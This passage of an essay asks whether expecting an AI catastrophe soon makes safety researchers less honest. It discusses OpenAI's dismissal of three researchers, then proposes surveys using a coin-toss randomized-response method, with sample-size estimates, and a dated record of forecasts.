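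Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the letter said the company did not remove that access when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. The researchers also denied being the source of a press leak. OpenAI answered that its investigation had found a significant breach beyond what the letter described, and that it generally kept employment matters private.

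Both sides are appealing to trust. A company may stop telling its staff things if it can't rely on them to keep secrets, and an outside evaluator will take longer to discover what has gone wrong if staff don't speak frankly. The researchers feared that news of the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, which would delay the discovery of problems even if OpenAI had good grounds for its decision. To judge who broke which trust, outsiders would need to see the policies in force at the time and what the researchers shared. Neither account mentions a forecast of catastrophe, so the case can't show whether expecting one soon affected anyone's conduct.

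### What would settle the question

A useful survey would ask safety researchers and campaigners, in separate questions, when they expect a catastrophe and how likely they think it is. It would also ask whether they had misled anyone about their work or beliefs in the past year. People working on other long-running causes, such as climate change, could answer the same questions for comparison. To distinguish the effect of expecting a catastrophe soon from the effects of group pressure and ambition, the survey would also need to ask about job security, funding sources and friends outside the field.

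People who have misled others may not admit it on a survey, but researchers have a method for asking embarrassing questions. Each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and truthfully answers whether they have misled someone if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" is an admission or a result of the coin toss. If 60% of people say yes, about 50% did so because the coin landed heads. The other 10% came from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of people have misled someone.

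This protection requires a much larger sample. A survey that asked directly would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% of one group and 20% of another. With the coin, it would need about 1,500 in each group, which is a lot for a small field.

A dated record of what the same people said and did over several years could work with fewer participants than a survey. Many forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, have both shortened and lengthened. As with companies' promises, the test is whether claims that take a long time to check weaken most when a forecast shortens and recover when it lengthens. High stakes and ambition would not produce that pattern unless they happened to rise and fall with the forecast. Nobody appears to have published such a record or survey.
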